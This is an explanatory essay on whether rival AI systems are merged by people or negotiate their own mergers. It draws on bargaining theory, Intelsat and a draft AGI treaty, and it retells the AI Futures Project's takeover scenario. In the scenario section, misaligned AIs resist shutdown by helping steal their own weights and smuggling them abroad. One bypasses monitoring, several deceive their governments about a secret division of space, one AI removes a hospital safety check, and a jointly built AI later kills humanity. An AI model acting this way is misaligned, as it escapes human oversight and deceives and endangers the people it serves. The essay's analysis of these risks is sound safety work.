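# Merging AI systems before or after humans lose control of them

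## What it means for AI systems to merge, and who can be a party

An AI merger combines two or more rival AI systems into one, or replaces them with a joint successor. Suppose two companies each own a system that does research, writes software and directs other machines. Each system works for its own side, and both sides spend heavily on staying ahead. The companies' lawyers and engineers could end the race by combining the systems while they still do what people tell them. If the companies don't do this, the systems might keep improving until people can no longer direct them, and some years later make a deal with each other. The merged system might look much the same in both cases, but different parties would write the terms, and that determines whether people can refuse them, shape them or benefit from them.

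### Mergers that people arrange

People can arrange a merger in at least four ways, which differ mostly in whose agreement it takes:

- A company buys its rival. Shareholders have to agree, and usually a competition authority does too. The buyer then decides whether to run both systems, retire one, or train a new one with the chips, data and staff of both firms.
- A government orders the companies on its territory to pool their systems. The owners may get compensation, but they have no veto.
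- Several states set up a common project by treaty. Governments consent, and companies and citizens take part only through them.
- Several owners commission a single system from the start, so that there is nothing to combine later. The bargaining over whose goals it serves happens before anyone builds it.

A takeover or a treaty combines the ownership of AI systems first, and may combine the systems themselves later. Two systems can run side by side under one board for years. All four cases count as mergers arranged by people because somebody can still call off the merger or order changes to the system afterwards.

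### Mergers that AIs negotiate

In a merger negotiated by AIs, systems that act on their own goals agree to combine. The cryptographer Wei Dai (2008) arrived at this idea by considering corporations in *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list on advanced AI. Two firms that want to gain from cooperating can either trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some deals because neither knows what the other knows. Merging avoids some of these costs, but for as long as the merged firm exists it bears agency costs, the losses that arise when managers and staff pursue their own ends instead of the owners'.

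Dai argued that two AIs would escape them, because they could build a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals and then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Each original AI would have to check the new one only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing rival runs. Minds that cannot merge this way might still rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal, with a trusted third party verifying the changes. Dai noted that this variant could stall once only two blocs remain, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

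If AIs can merge that easily, Dai suggested, any society of them may merge voluntarily until a singleton remains. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship and a sufficiently powerful machine would all qualify. Bostrom also thought that a singleton, once formed, might be stable forever, which makes the terms of the last merger more important.

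All this assumes goals that somebody can write down and add up, and it is far from obvious that today's neural networks have any.

### Whose goals, and how much of each

Dai's weighted average has a simple form. Let U1 be a number that scores any outcome by the goals of AI 1, and U2 a number that does the same for AI 2. The joint successor then tries to make this sum as large as possible:

U = w·U1 + (1−w)·U2

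The weight w ranges from 0, where the successor serves only the goals of AI 2, to 1, where it serves only those of AI 1.

Dai's message did not specify how to set w. In one proposal, called the "values handshake", the AIs set w equal to AI 1's chance of winning a fight between them. The reasoning is that a fight would destroy resources both could use and leave the winner vulnerable to third parties. If both can predict the odds, they can instead write those odds into the successor's goals.

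Suppose AI 1 would win a war against AI 2 with a probability of 60%, so w = 0.6. AI 1 tries to produce as much solar power as possible, and AI 2 tries to grow as much forest as possible. They compete for land that is half desert and half river valley. Each AI gets a score from 0 to 100, where 100 means that it has all the land. The desert is good for solar panels, so it is worth 80 points to AI 1 and 20 to AI 2. The valleys are worth 20 points to AI 1 and 80 to AI 2. A war would ruin a quarter of everything, leaving 75 points for the winner and none for the loser.

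| What the AIs do | AI 1 can expect | AI 2 can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 0.6 × 75 = 45 | 0.4 × 75 = 30 |
| Divide desert and valleys in half | 50 | 50 |
| Merge with w = 0.6 | 80 | 80 |

The successor considers each kind of land separately. In the desert, solar panels would add 0.6 × 80 = 48 to U and forest would add 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the desert gets panels. In the valleys, forest would add 32 and panels 12, so the valleys get forest. A well-designed treaty could also give each AI 80, by assigning the desert to AI 1 and the valleys to AI 2. But the two AIs would then have to police a border and bargain again each time something changed, and Dai expected a merger to remove these burdens.

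The weight of 0.6 did not mean that AI 1 would get 60% of anything, though. Suppose both AIs valued every acre equally. Each acre would then add more to U as solar panels than as forest, by a ratio of 0.6 to 0.4, so the successor would cover the whole territory with panels. AI 2 would refuse, because it would get nothing from the merger and could expect 30 points from war. The weight also depends on the units. If all of AI 2's scores were multiplied by ten, its preferences would not change, but the same w would now heavily favour it. The parties have to agree on a common scale before they can infer anything about w from their odds of winning.

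Within two months, Dai (2008) found a version of the first problem in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. He imagined one AI that succeeds only if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and another that needs 60% for staples, so they cannot both succeed. A successor that maximizes the sum of their goals would pursue whichever target is even slightly likelier to work. The AI with the less likely target can predict this and will refuse to merge. A lottery would help. The AIs would hand over their power, a coin flip that both trust would pick one of the goals, and the successor would pursue only that goal. But the AIs would then have agreed on a procedure, and no weighted sum of their goals describes what they wanted from it.

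Differences in belief can also prevent a merger. In Dai's other example, two AIs find a locked safe. Trying a combination costs a dollar, which would bring 2 units of value if spent elsewhere, and each AI values the contents at 3 units. Each is 90% sure of its own guess, but the guesses differ. Alone, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from trying. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each guess a probability of 45%, expects only 1.35 units and leaves the safe shut. Both AIs foresee this and stay separate. Dai concluded that standard decision theory, which models individuals, does not suit AIs that have to represent groups, including those designed from the start to benefit whole societies. Several companies or states that jointly commission one system would therefore face the same problem as two merging AIs.

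### What each side gets if talks fail

AI 2 turned down the all-solar successor because it could do better by walking away. In economics, the disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash used it to work out what two rational parties should expect from a deal. He assumed, among other things, that the parties leave no joint gain unused and that neither is the better haggler. From his assumptions, he proved that the parties must choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. When money can change hands freely, this deal gives each party an equal profit.

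Say companies A and B can earn 100 million dollars together, while alone A would earn 30 million and B 10 million. Cooperation adds 60 million, which they split equally, so A ends up with 60 million and B with 40 million. In millions, the gains are 30 and 30, with a product of 900. Splitting the whole 100 million evenly would give gains of 20 and 40, with a product of only 800.

If A improves until it could earn 70 million alone, while B and the joint total stay the same, cooperation adds only 20 million and the split becomes 80 to 20. B's income from the deal has halved, even though B is no worse at what it does. The worry about waiting is that people will be in B's position and an AI in A's, so people will be able to ask for less as the AI comes to need them less.

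B can rationally agree to a merger that leaves it worse off than it was before A existed. Suppose B used to earn 25 million, and A has since taken most of its customers. Signing for 20 million is still rational, because the alternative is 10 million. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that the same applies to people in general, because bargaining guarantees them only their disagreement payoff, which can be lower than what they had before AI.

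Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases where neither party can hurt the other without the other's consent, such as two people swapping belongings. Two AIs that might go to war could harm each other. A threat then moves the disagreement point, so each has a reason to make failed talks worse for the other. The economist József Sákovics helped develop a model for such cases, in which the agreement depends on how the conflict would end if talks broke down. The model supports the general idea behind the values handshake, that power in a fight carries over into the terms of a peace. It does not show that w should equal the chance of winning, and the solar example gives some reason to doubt that it should.

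### Three things a seat at the table can mean

People who ask for humanity to have a seat at the table may have quite different things in mind.

Giving people a seat in the merger may mean that it cannot go ahead without their consent. A shareholder has this kind of seat when a takeover requires their vote. In Nash's terms, people are then one of the bargainers, and what they get depends on their disagreement point, which is what they would have if no deal were reached. They keep the seat only as long as the other parties cannot proceed without them.

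They may mean that an agent represents people, as a lawyer represents a client. An AI could do this for its principals, the people, companies or states it acts for. It would bargain with other AIs over U1, on the understanding that U1 describes what its principals want. This works only if the agent is faithful and the other AIs can deal with it. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* raises doubts about whether an AI that lets people shut it down could merge at all with one that does not.

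Or they may only mean that people benefit. A child named in a will benefits without signing anything or having a representative. If AI 1 happens to care about human welfare, then U1 includes human welfare, and a merger with a reasonably large w preserves some of that. People in this position might live very well, but they could not refuse the merger, and nobody would be obliged to consult them.

### A period, with no fixed date

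If humans lose control of AI systems, they will probably lose it over a period of years. Control includes at least the abilities to direct, correct and stop a system, and people could lose these at different times, and earlier in one company than in another. They could also keep the formal right to approve what a system does long after they can no longer check it. The Decoder described a chart in which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, divides the path into stages, from programming by people alone, through simple chatbots, to systems that might train themselves. At the time of that report, human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. A merger could easily happen partway through this process. If a board signed the merger contract, people would still formally have arranged the merger, even if an AI had drafted the contract and nobody on the board could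 tell whether the weights in it were good.

In late 2026 people still owned and directed the leading systems. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led an independent index of model ability with a score of 65, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, and that OpenAI let only approved security customers use its GPT-6 Cyber. AI was already doing some of the research behind such systems. In September, Anthropic rated Claude as leading about a quarter of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026), though EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) added that none of the rated work was fully autonomous. The nonprofit METR spent 11 weeks examining the company and published its findings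 in early November. Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the rate of the period before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Researchers remained in control and used AI largely as an assistant, but METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to the conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the ground that the details would help others go faster too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid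 Slowdown Calls* (2026).

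## A scenario in which both kinds of merger happen

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two companies merge, a president forces a third to sell most of its computers, and AI systems make two deals of their own, all within about three months. The AI Futures Project is a research group that writes detailed forecasts about AI. The story is about 6,000 words long, uses invented companies, and reworks AI 2027, a scenario the group published in April 2025. It is useful because the author had to decide at each step who would agree to a merger and who would know about it, though a story can't be evidence that its events will happen. The author, whom the commentary calls Steven, described the plot as his view of what is most likely. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped him choose the events, broadly agreed on a much weaker claim, that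 the events are at least plausible.

When the story opens in early 2027, the American company OpenBrain is one month ahead of its rivals NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, and more than six months ahead of the Chinese company DeepCent. By autumn the most important AI systems are OpenBrain's Agent-4, Elaris's Elara-3 and DeepCent's Deep-1. Only Elara-3 is aligned with the people it works for, and Agent-4 knowingly works against its makers.

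### Two mergers that people arrange

The chief executives of Elaris and NeuroMorph start talking privately in the summer. One of NeuroMorph's models has removed a safety check from hospital software, and four patients have died. The company has since retrained its AI, but can't rule out that the new version is just better at hiding bad behaviour. Both companies also fear that OpenBrain will reach superintelligence first. In October a whistleblower leaks a memo about Agent-4's misalignment to the New York Times, which prompts the two companies to merge. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40% of the combined company, its chief executive becomes president, and Elara-3 becomes the only flagship model.

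So the owners consent and get something in return. The story includes no shareholder vote or competition review, but nobody seems to hide the deal. The companies keep one system and compensate the other side in shares, rather than blending their AIs' goals as in Dai's weighted average. NeuroMorph's owners can accept this because they can benefit even if their own model doesn't survive. An AI with its own goals would probably want its replacement to have those goals too.

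A month later, OpenBrain gets no such choice. The US government has made Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other for misalignment. The results are ambiguous, but the President decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not to be misaligned and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. American intelligence then discovers that China has pulled ahead. In response, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which in the story lets him compel private companies to pool resources, to sell most of OpenBrain's compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on) to Elaris. He chooses this over merging Elaris into OpenBrain because Elara-3 looks increasingly trustworthy in tests, while OpenBrain's older Agent-3 may also be misaligned. Elaris now spends 20% of its compute on alignment and control, up from 7% in the summer, and a new Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders makes the decisions that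 matter for national security.

The President may get his way too easily here. In their notes to the 2025 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland expected a huge political and legal nightmare if chief executives resisted a forced consolidation, and suggested that the government might have to win them over by bringing them in. Roughly this happens in one ending of AI 2027, where the leaders of OpenBrain's rivals agree to a soft nationalization in return for concessions, including a place in the project.

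The US also offers its closest allies, including Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, seats on the Oversight Committee. These allies have no veto and can vote only on certain high-stakes decisions, including any that might give the US a decisive advantage in a global conflict. They still have more say than most countries.

### A merger inside DeepCent

The AIs' first deal happens in early October, at about the same time as the deal between Elaris and NeuroMorph. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even the hackers don't know it helped them. DeepCent's staff give the copy to Deep-1 and tell it to learn what it can, with some caution. Deep-1 bypasses their monitoring, runs a few copies of Agent-4 and makes a deal with it. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both systems then work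 interdependently throughout DeepCent, an arrangement the author compares to a corporate merger.

No human in either country consents to this or hears about it. Yet people still own every machine involved and can switch them off. Later that month DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4, without knowing about the merger. By then Deep-1 has become so much more capable that the company renames it Deep-2, and Agent-4 has smuggled its weights out to crypto-mining farms and cloud providers around the world.

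This is hard to classify as a merger before or after people lose control. DeepCent's managers can direct and stop their AI, Deep-1, in the sense that they hold its off switch. But Deep-1 already handles security, writes the training code and chooses the experiments, so they depend on it to tell them when to use the switch.

The two AIs also merge less completely than Dai had in mind. They don't build a successor that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and when they later divide up resources, each gets its own share. The author thought the best policy for each AI would be to cooperate as long as that benefited it and to defect as soon as it could seize power alone. Neither defects, because neither is ever strong enough to do without the other.

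### How the weaker side gets three quarters of space

After both countries have shut Agent-4 down, it leaks its weights across the internet and offers its services to the leaders of several dozen countries. More than a dozen governments, including those of Russia, India and Brazil, refuse American inspections and start using it. Many countries eventually let it direct drone swarms and cruise missiles. It also works with a few terrorist groups to make viruses. Meanwhile, Deep-2 gains control over much of China's military technology.

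Even so, the two AIs put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They could gather more weapons by waiting, but the US has far more compute, and Elara-3 would improve faster than they would, so they decide to force a crisis. In December, Iranian drones hit an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the US continues to advance its AI. When the US retaliates only moderately, Agent-4 and Deep-2 contact Elara-3 directly and propose a settlement. Elara-3 can do as it sees fit with Earth, and the three will divide the rest of the universe. They agree that Deep-2 will get 50% of space, Agent-4 will get 25%, and Elara-3 will look after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies.

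Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, so three quarters is far more than their strength warrants. Elara-3 has two reasons to accept a smaller share. A war would kill many people, which Elara-3 wants to avoid for its own sake. It is also as risk-averse as the people it represents, so it would rather give up some of its share than risk losing everything. The other two AIs have less to lose. If they do nothing, the US will outcompete them anyway, and if they win a war, they get whole galaxies.

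Nash's bargaining rule can show how these reasons might produce such a lopsided split. The calculation here is not the author's, and all its inputs are invented except for the 10%. Suppose that, without a war, all of space is worth 100 points to the US side and a quarter of it is worth 90, because a quarter is already more than people know how to use. Victory after a terrible war is worth 70 points. With a 90% chance of winning, war is worth 0.9 × 70 = 63 points to the US side. The two AIs value each percent of space equally and don't mind the destruction, so with a 10% chance of winning, war is worth 10 points to them.

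| Split of space (US side / AIs) | US side's gain over war | AIs' gain over war | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 / 10 | 99 − 63 = 36 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 0 |
| 50 / 50 | 95 − 63 = 32 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 1,280 |
| 25 / 75 | 90 − 63 = 27 | 75 − 10 = 65 | 1,755 |
| 10 / 90 | 80 − 63 = 17 | 90 − 10 = 80 | 1,360 |

Of these four splits, the one from the story has the largest product. If the US side also valued each percent of space equally, the same rule would give it 76.5%. The damage from war also matters, because if winning did no damage, fighting would be worth 90 points and the US side would gain nothing by settling for a quarter. An AI that faithfully represents cautious people can therefore concede a great deal to one that isn't cautious.

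Agent-4 and Deep-2 divide their own three quarters by a simpler rule. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese Communist Party, which is much more powerful than any government that hosts Agent-4.

### Consensus-1, and who knows what it is for

None of the three AIs has any reason to trust the others to keep this bargain, so they design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Officially, Consensus-1 will enforce an arms control treaty for AI, which most of the world is desperate for by now. It will also enforce the division of space once people start going there, though the treaty doesn't mention this.

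The plan depends on hardware. Factories make new chips that can run only Consensus-1, and countries gradually replace their old ones. AI 2027, where the idea first appeared, explains why nobody would dare to cheat partway through. If one side defects when it has replaced 30% of its chips, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Hidden data centres don't help much, because most of a country's own machines would be bound to hunt them down.

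The new chips take nearly a year to make. Meanwhile, the governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute, cut the fast cables between the remaining chips so nobody can train a new model, and accept stifling surveillance. The economy is in disarray for months. By the end of 2028, Consensus-1 runs on most of the world's AI chips.

Elara-3 reports the whole discussion to the White House, which decides that the deal is its only option and consents to terms its agent has already negotiated. Agent-4 and Deep-2 tell their governments about the treaty but leave out the division of space. China signs without knowing that its own AI has made a deal at its expense. Its leaders find out only when Elara-3 helps overthrow them, sometime in the following decades.

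America's allies don't seem to do much better. The AIs keep the real purpose of Consensus-1 secret from all but the highest levels of the US government. Taken literally, this excludes the allied members of the Oversight Committee, who were supposed to vote on decisions of this size. Elara-3 holds a quarter of space partly for the allies' benefit, under a deal that nobody has shown them. The official story for the public is that the worries about Agent-4 were overblown.

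In the scenario, world leaders accept Consensus-1, a successor they can't check, for three reasons: they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, the AIs are far more intelligent and can easily trick them, and they have few alternatives apart from war. The AIs can trust Consensus-1 because they designed it. The leaders also trust it, many of them mistakenly.

Deception can't fully explain the agreement, though, because the White House knows the terms. It agrees because the alternative looks worse. A faithful agent gives the White House accurate information and a real chance to refuse, but it can't make refusing attractive.

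The author argued more broadly that both sides can often gain from cooperation, but only if they can make credible commitments. In October, mutual dependence is enough to make Agent-4's and Deep-1's commitments credible. It would not be enough in December, because Elara-3 might soon become strong enough to crush the other two, and a side that expects to grow stronger can't easily promise to behave as if it hadn't. He compared Consensus-1 to a government, to which people submit so that their neighbours can't steal from them. People in the story mostly can't get credible commitments from the AIs, but the temporary restrictions work only because people had already invested in ways of monitoring chips. The author said that writing the scenario made this work seem more important to him.

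### Kokotajlo's doubts, and two earlier endings

Kokotajlo liked the scenario, but wrote in the AI Futures Project's commentary that so much upheaval within a few months, followed by a grand treaty, felt "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He thought the US might instead have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a third world war. He still took the plot seriously because similar things happen quite often in his group's tabletop exercises, in which people play the governments, companies and AIs. That is weak support, since the players may well share the assumptions of the people who designed the exercise.

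He also conceded a flaw in the more hopeful ending of AI 2027, where Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when people decide to shut it down. In that ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and OpenBrain eventually builds an aligned AI called Safer-4. China's DeepCent-2, which is misaligned, secretly offers to betray China in July 2028. The two AIs agree on a division of space, a treaty for show, and a Consensus-1 to enforce their actual agreement. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells China only about the treaty.

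So far this is nearly the same story, but Safer-4 gets most of space because its side is stronger. DeepCent-2 even agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for an extra few percent of space. The same group therefore wrote the bargaining in two ways, once with shares based on strength and once with a large bonus for the side that fears war less. Neither story shows which version is more realistic. After the 2028 deal, people live well, with a basic income and cures for many diseases, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials holds hard power. The story leaves open whether they ever give it up.

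In the other ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. This time both of the AIs that bargain are misaligned. In 2029 the American and Chinese governments formally agree to replace them with Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. International monitors watch as the US swaps its chips. But Consensus-1 is a compromise between the two AIs and inherits only their values. People enjoy great luxury until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 kills almost all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

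Steven was surprised that his ending came out so close to the hopeful one. He had tried one version without Consensus-1 and another in which it protected the interests of many nations, but he ran into problems with both. He couldn't tell whether this revealed something about the world or only a lack of imagination. He also pointed out that he had taken the idea from the earlier scenario, so the resemblance doesn't independently confirm that AIs would choose such a device.

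### What the story assumes

The plot needs AI to improve extremely fast. The author thought most of it would still hold if it began in 2030 or 2035, but said it depends heavily on the speed of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman ability. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, sceptics object that AI research needs computing power for experiments, so adding more automated researchers may not speed it up much. The scenario's defenders reply that intelligence can still save time in many small ways, though the post concedes that this is partly armchair reasoning. If the sceptics are right, governments would have years to inspect Consensus-1 and develop ways of checking chips. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would also have less reason to force a crisis before Elara-3 overtakes them.

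At least one leading company also has to succeed at alignment. The author admitted he was more optimistic about this than the rest of the AI Futures Project. He argued that a race between several companies makes it more likely that one of them succeeds, although it also makes misaligned systems more likely. In the scenario, everything that people get from the December deal depends on Elara-3, and people in Washington know the terms only because of it. But Elara-3 serves the United States and its allies, and other countries have no guarantee that they count as allies.

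Finally, the AIs have to be able to build a successor that both sides can trust. *AI 2027* called this impossible today but expected it to be easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligence, because a method that can bind an AI to a company's specification could also bind it to a treaty. Gatlen, in *AI 2027 Response*, found the deal between Agent-5 and DeepCent implausible because such unequal powers would struggle to negotiate. Gatlen also expected advanced AIs to worry that their own successors might be misaligned. The first objection has less force against the 2026 scenario, where the two sides are more evenly matched, but the second applies fully. Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 will honour their bargain. The scenario's author considered it plausible that the deal would instead collapse into a world war, and he had it hold largely because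 that was easier to model.

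## The case for merging while people are in charge, and the fear that few people would benefit

In the scenario, the White House accepts the December deal because it has no better option left. People who want to merge AI projects early would like to bargain while other options remain, for two reasons. Owners and governments now control the chips, the staff and the law, so no merger can go ahead without them. And nobody knows which company or country will finish first, so even the favourites have a reason to share.

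Bostrom made the second point in 2005, in a parenthetical sentence. He worried that one state, group or person might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to harm everyone else or to grab enormous resources. Such a winner might well become a singleton. A singleton that people set up before anyone has that lead could share the benefits more equally. He also briefly warned that people living under a bad singleton would lack the protections available when a single state goes bad. Rivals can overtake a bad state, some of its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to a better-run neighbor.

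He developed the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading group's summary of the part of chapter 14 on collaboration, rivals close to finishing are tempted to cut corners. Bostrom expected a joint effort to bring more work on safety, slower progress, less damage from conflict and a more equal outcome. He wanted partners to start early, while none of them knew who would gain most. But early on, few people consider the project important enough to negotiate about. For the meantime, he proposed the principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

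One member of the reading group replied that everyone would support this until somebody got ahead, and that only an early collaboration nobody could leave would stop the leader from taking everything. That is a reason to merge the projects, and to expect less from pledges such as OpenAI's promise to assist a rival that gets close to AGI first.

### What each side gains by signing early

Suppose two rivals compete for everything that advanced AI will produce. The winner takes all of it, and each has a 50% chance of winning. Like most people, both care more about the first part of a fortune than the last, so a share x of the total is worth √x to them. The gamble is worth 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0 = 0.5 to each, while a guaranteed half is worth √0.5, or about 0.71. Both would therefore sign an agreement to split the total equally while neither knows who will win.

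Each would even have accepted a quarter of the total, since √0.25 = 0.5. Together they need only half the total to be as well off as if they had raced, so they can bargain over the other half.

If one of them pulls ahead and its chance of winning rises to 90%, the gamble, which is its disagreement point, is worth 0.9 to it. It therefore accepts no less than 81% of the total, because √0.81 = 0.9. The other side's gamble is worth 0.1, so it would accept as little as 1%. In general, a party with a chance p of winning needs at least p² of the total.

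| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the rival accepts | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
| 99% | 98.01% | 0.01% | 1.98% |

The two could still agree to merge at any point in the table, but the rival would get less and less. Under Nash's bargaining rule, it would get half at the start and about 8% once the leader has a 90% chance. The leader also has less and less reason to merge. At 99%, less than 2% of the total is left to gain, and the delays and leaked secrets from a merger could easily outweigh that.

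The argument depends on diminishing returns. If both sides valued every percent equally, a 50% chance of getting everything would be worth the same as a guaranteed half, and neither would gain by signing. *Superintelligence 28* suggests that returns may diminish less in future, for instance if resources can buy extra time instead of entertainment that nobody has time for. The founder of an AI company may also care more about the last 10% of the world than most people do.

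Danger probably gives a leader more reason to merge than uncertainty does. Suppose a race carries a 20% chance that the AIs escape control and both sides get nothing, and that a merger would remove this risk. The leader's position is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the leader would accept 52% instead of 81%. So a company that takes the risk seriously has good reason to share even when everybody can see who is ahead. This seems the stronger argument for an early merger, but it holds only if the merged project is safer.

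### People outside the race

A deal between two rivals doesn't by itself help anyone else. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) extended the argument to people in general. It borrowed the veil of ignorance from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. With AI, people really are partly ignorant of their place, because nobody is sure who will build superintelligence, or when or where. Most people would therefore benefit from something like an insurance scheme that redistributes part of the gains.

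The same holds for power. Most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, although both options average one life.

Two of their other arguments for sharing would hold even if everyone knew who would win. The first is fairness: a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI bears part of the risk, so she should get part of the benefit. The second is that sharing could become very cheap. If the world economy doubled about six times, growing to between 50 and 75 times its starting size, 5% of output would pay everyone alive $40,000 a year. At that point, whether the AI's owner gives anything at all matters more than whether the owner gives away 0.1% or 10%.

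This has some bearing on how many owners a merged project should have. If a single owner has a 30% chance of giving nothing, three owners who each control a part and decide independently have only a 2.7% chance of all giving nothing. Real owners would influence each other, so the true chance would be higher, but several owners still look safer than one.

Bostrom and colleagues also argued for hurrying, because a sufficiently capable AI could be what they called a super-persuader, able to talk almost any person or group into almost any deal. Once such systems exist, a signature on a merger contract is very weak evidence of consent. People who want their consent to count would need to give or refuse it before then.

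### Intelsat, where the leader took most of the votes

States have tried to pool a dangerous technology before, most famously under the Baruch Plan for atomic energy in 1946. But some of the most detailed proposals for AI borrow from Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first worldwide system of communications satellites. The history of Intelsat given here comes from *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful thinking that people can.

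In the early 1960s the United States was far enough ahead to build a global satellite communications system alone. But the government feared that AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from America, would build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. The government also wanted to win over the developing world in the Cold War, and imposing an American system would have undermined that effort. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on the system. Two years later the US, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed an interim agreement.

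Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. The US started with 60.1%, partly because long domestic calls to places like Hawaii and Guam counted. A cap on newcomers' votes kept the US share from falling below 50.5%, so it could block any decision. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required the support of at least some Europeans. For some of these, including decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so Europe alone could delay such a decision but not stop it, though the US still needed an ally. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

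Members put in capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the inventions. Their companies got contracts if they were competitive on price and quality. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the system covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

Within a month of the 1962 law, the US government had decided to leave developing countries and the United Nations out of the first negotiations, partly because it expected them to want one vote per country. Developing countries still gained, because many joined later and rules against price discrimination meant that when competition forced prices down in rich countries, poor countries paid less too.

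The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They settled for a promise that everybody would renegotiate. All sides expected the American lead to shrink, and the permanent terms of 1973 were much better for the allies. Those terms capped the American vote at 40%, took the management away from COMSAT by 1979, and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. Regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took business from Intelsat, and it became a private company in 2001.

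The renegotiation is the most encouraging part of this story for weaker partners, but the least likely to be repeated with AI. The US gave up votes it expected to lose anyway. Forethought acknowledged that if American dominance grows, the US may be less willing to trade later influence for a quick start. But the US needs its allies more for AI than it did for satellites. It relies on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that make advanced chips and on TSMC in Taiwan for the chips themselves. Whoever controls such a chokepoint has leverage until somebody finds a replacement.

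### A consortium of countries

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the Intelsat model into a plain-English draft treaty. Forethought published it as work in progress and warned that many of the specifics are surely wrong. The nine founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI, pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and stop all other frontier training on their territory. This would in effect merge the rival projects, though the plan leaves open whose model survives.

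| Who holds the equity | Share | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Only if they join |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

A country is in good standing if it verifiably doesn't train frontier models without permission and hasn't attacked members. It then gets limited access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members won't use AI against its sovereignty, and a share of 10% of the profits. Half of that 10% is split equally among these countries and half by population. If 150 countries qualified, each would get a thirtieth of 1% of the profits, plus an amount based on its population. The consortium would cut off all other countries from AI-related trade.

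Most decisions need only a simple majority, so the US could take them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include which company builds the AI, when to deploy it, and what goals it may have (and so, indirectly, how much weight each owner's wishes get).

The voting rule protects the allies less than it seems to. Votes follow equity, but shares owned by companies carry none. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23%, and the countries in good standing stayed outside, the US would have 52 of the remaining 67 votes, or 78%, enough to reach two thirds without any ally. The allies would then depend entirely on the second condition, the consent of six founders, which the draft treaty leaves out. The omission is probably a mistake, because the rest of the plan relies on that condition, but without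 it the US would no longer need the allies' consent, at least on paper.

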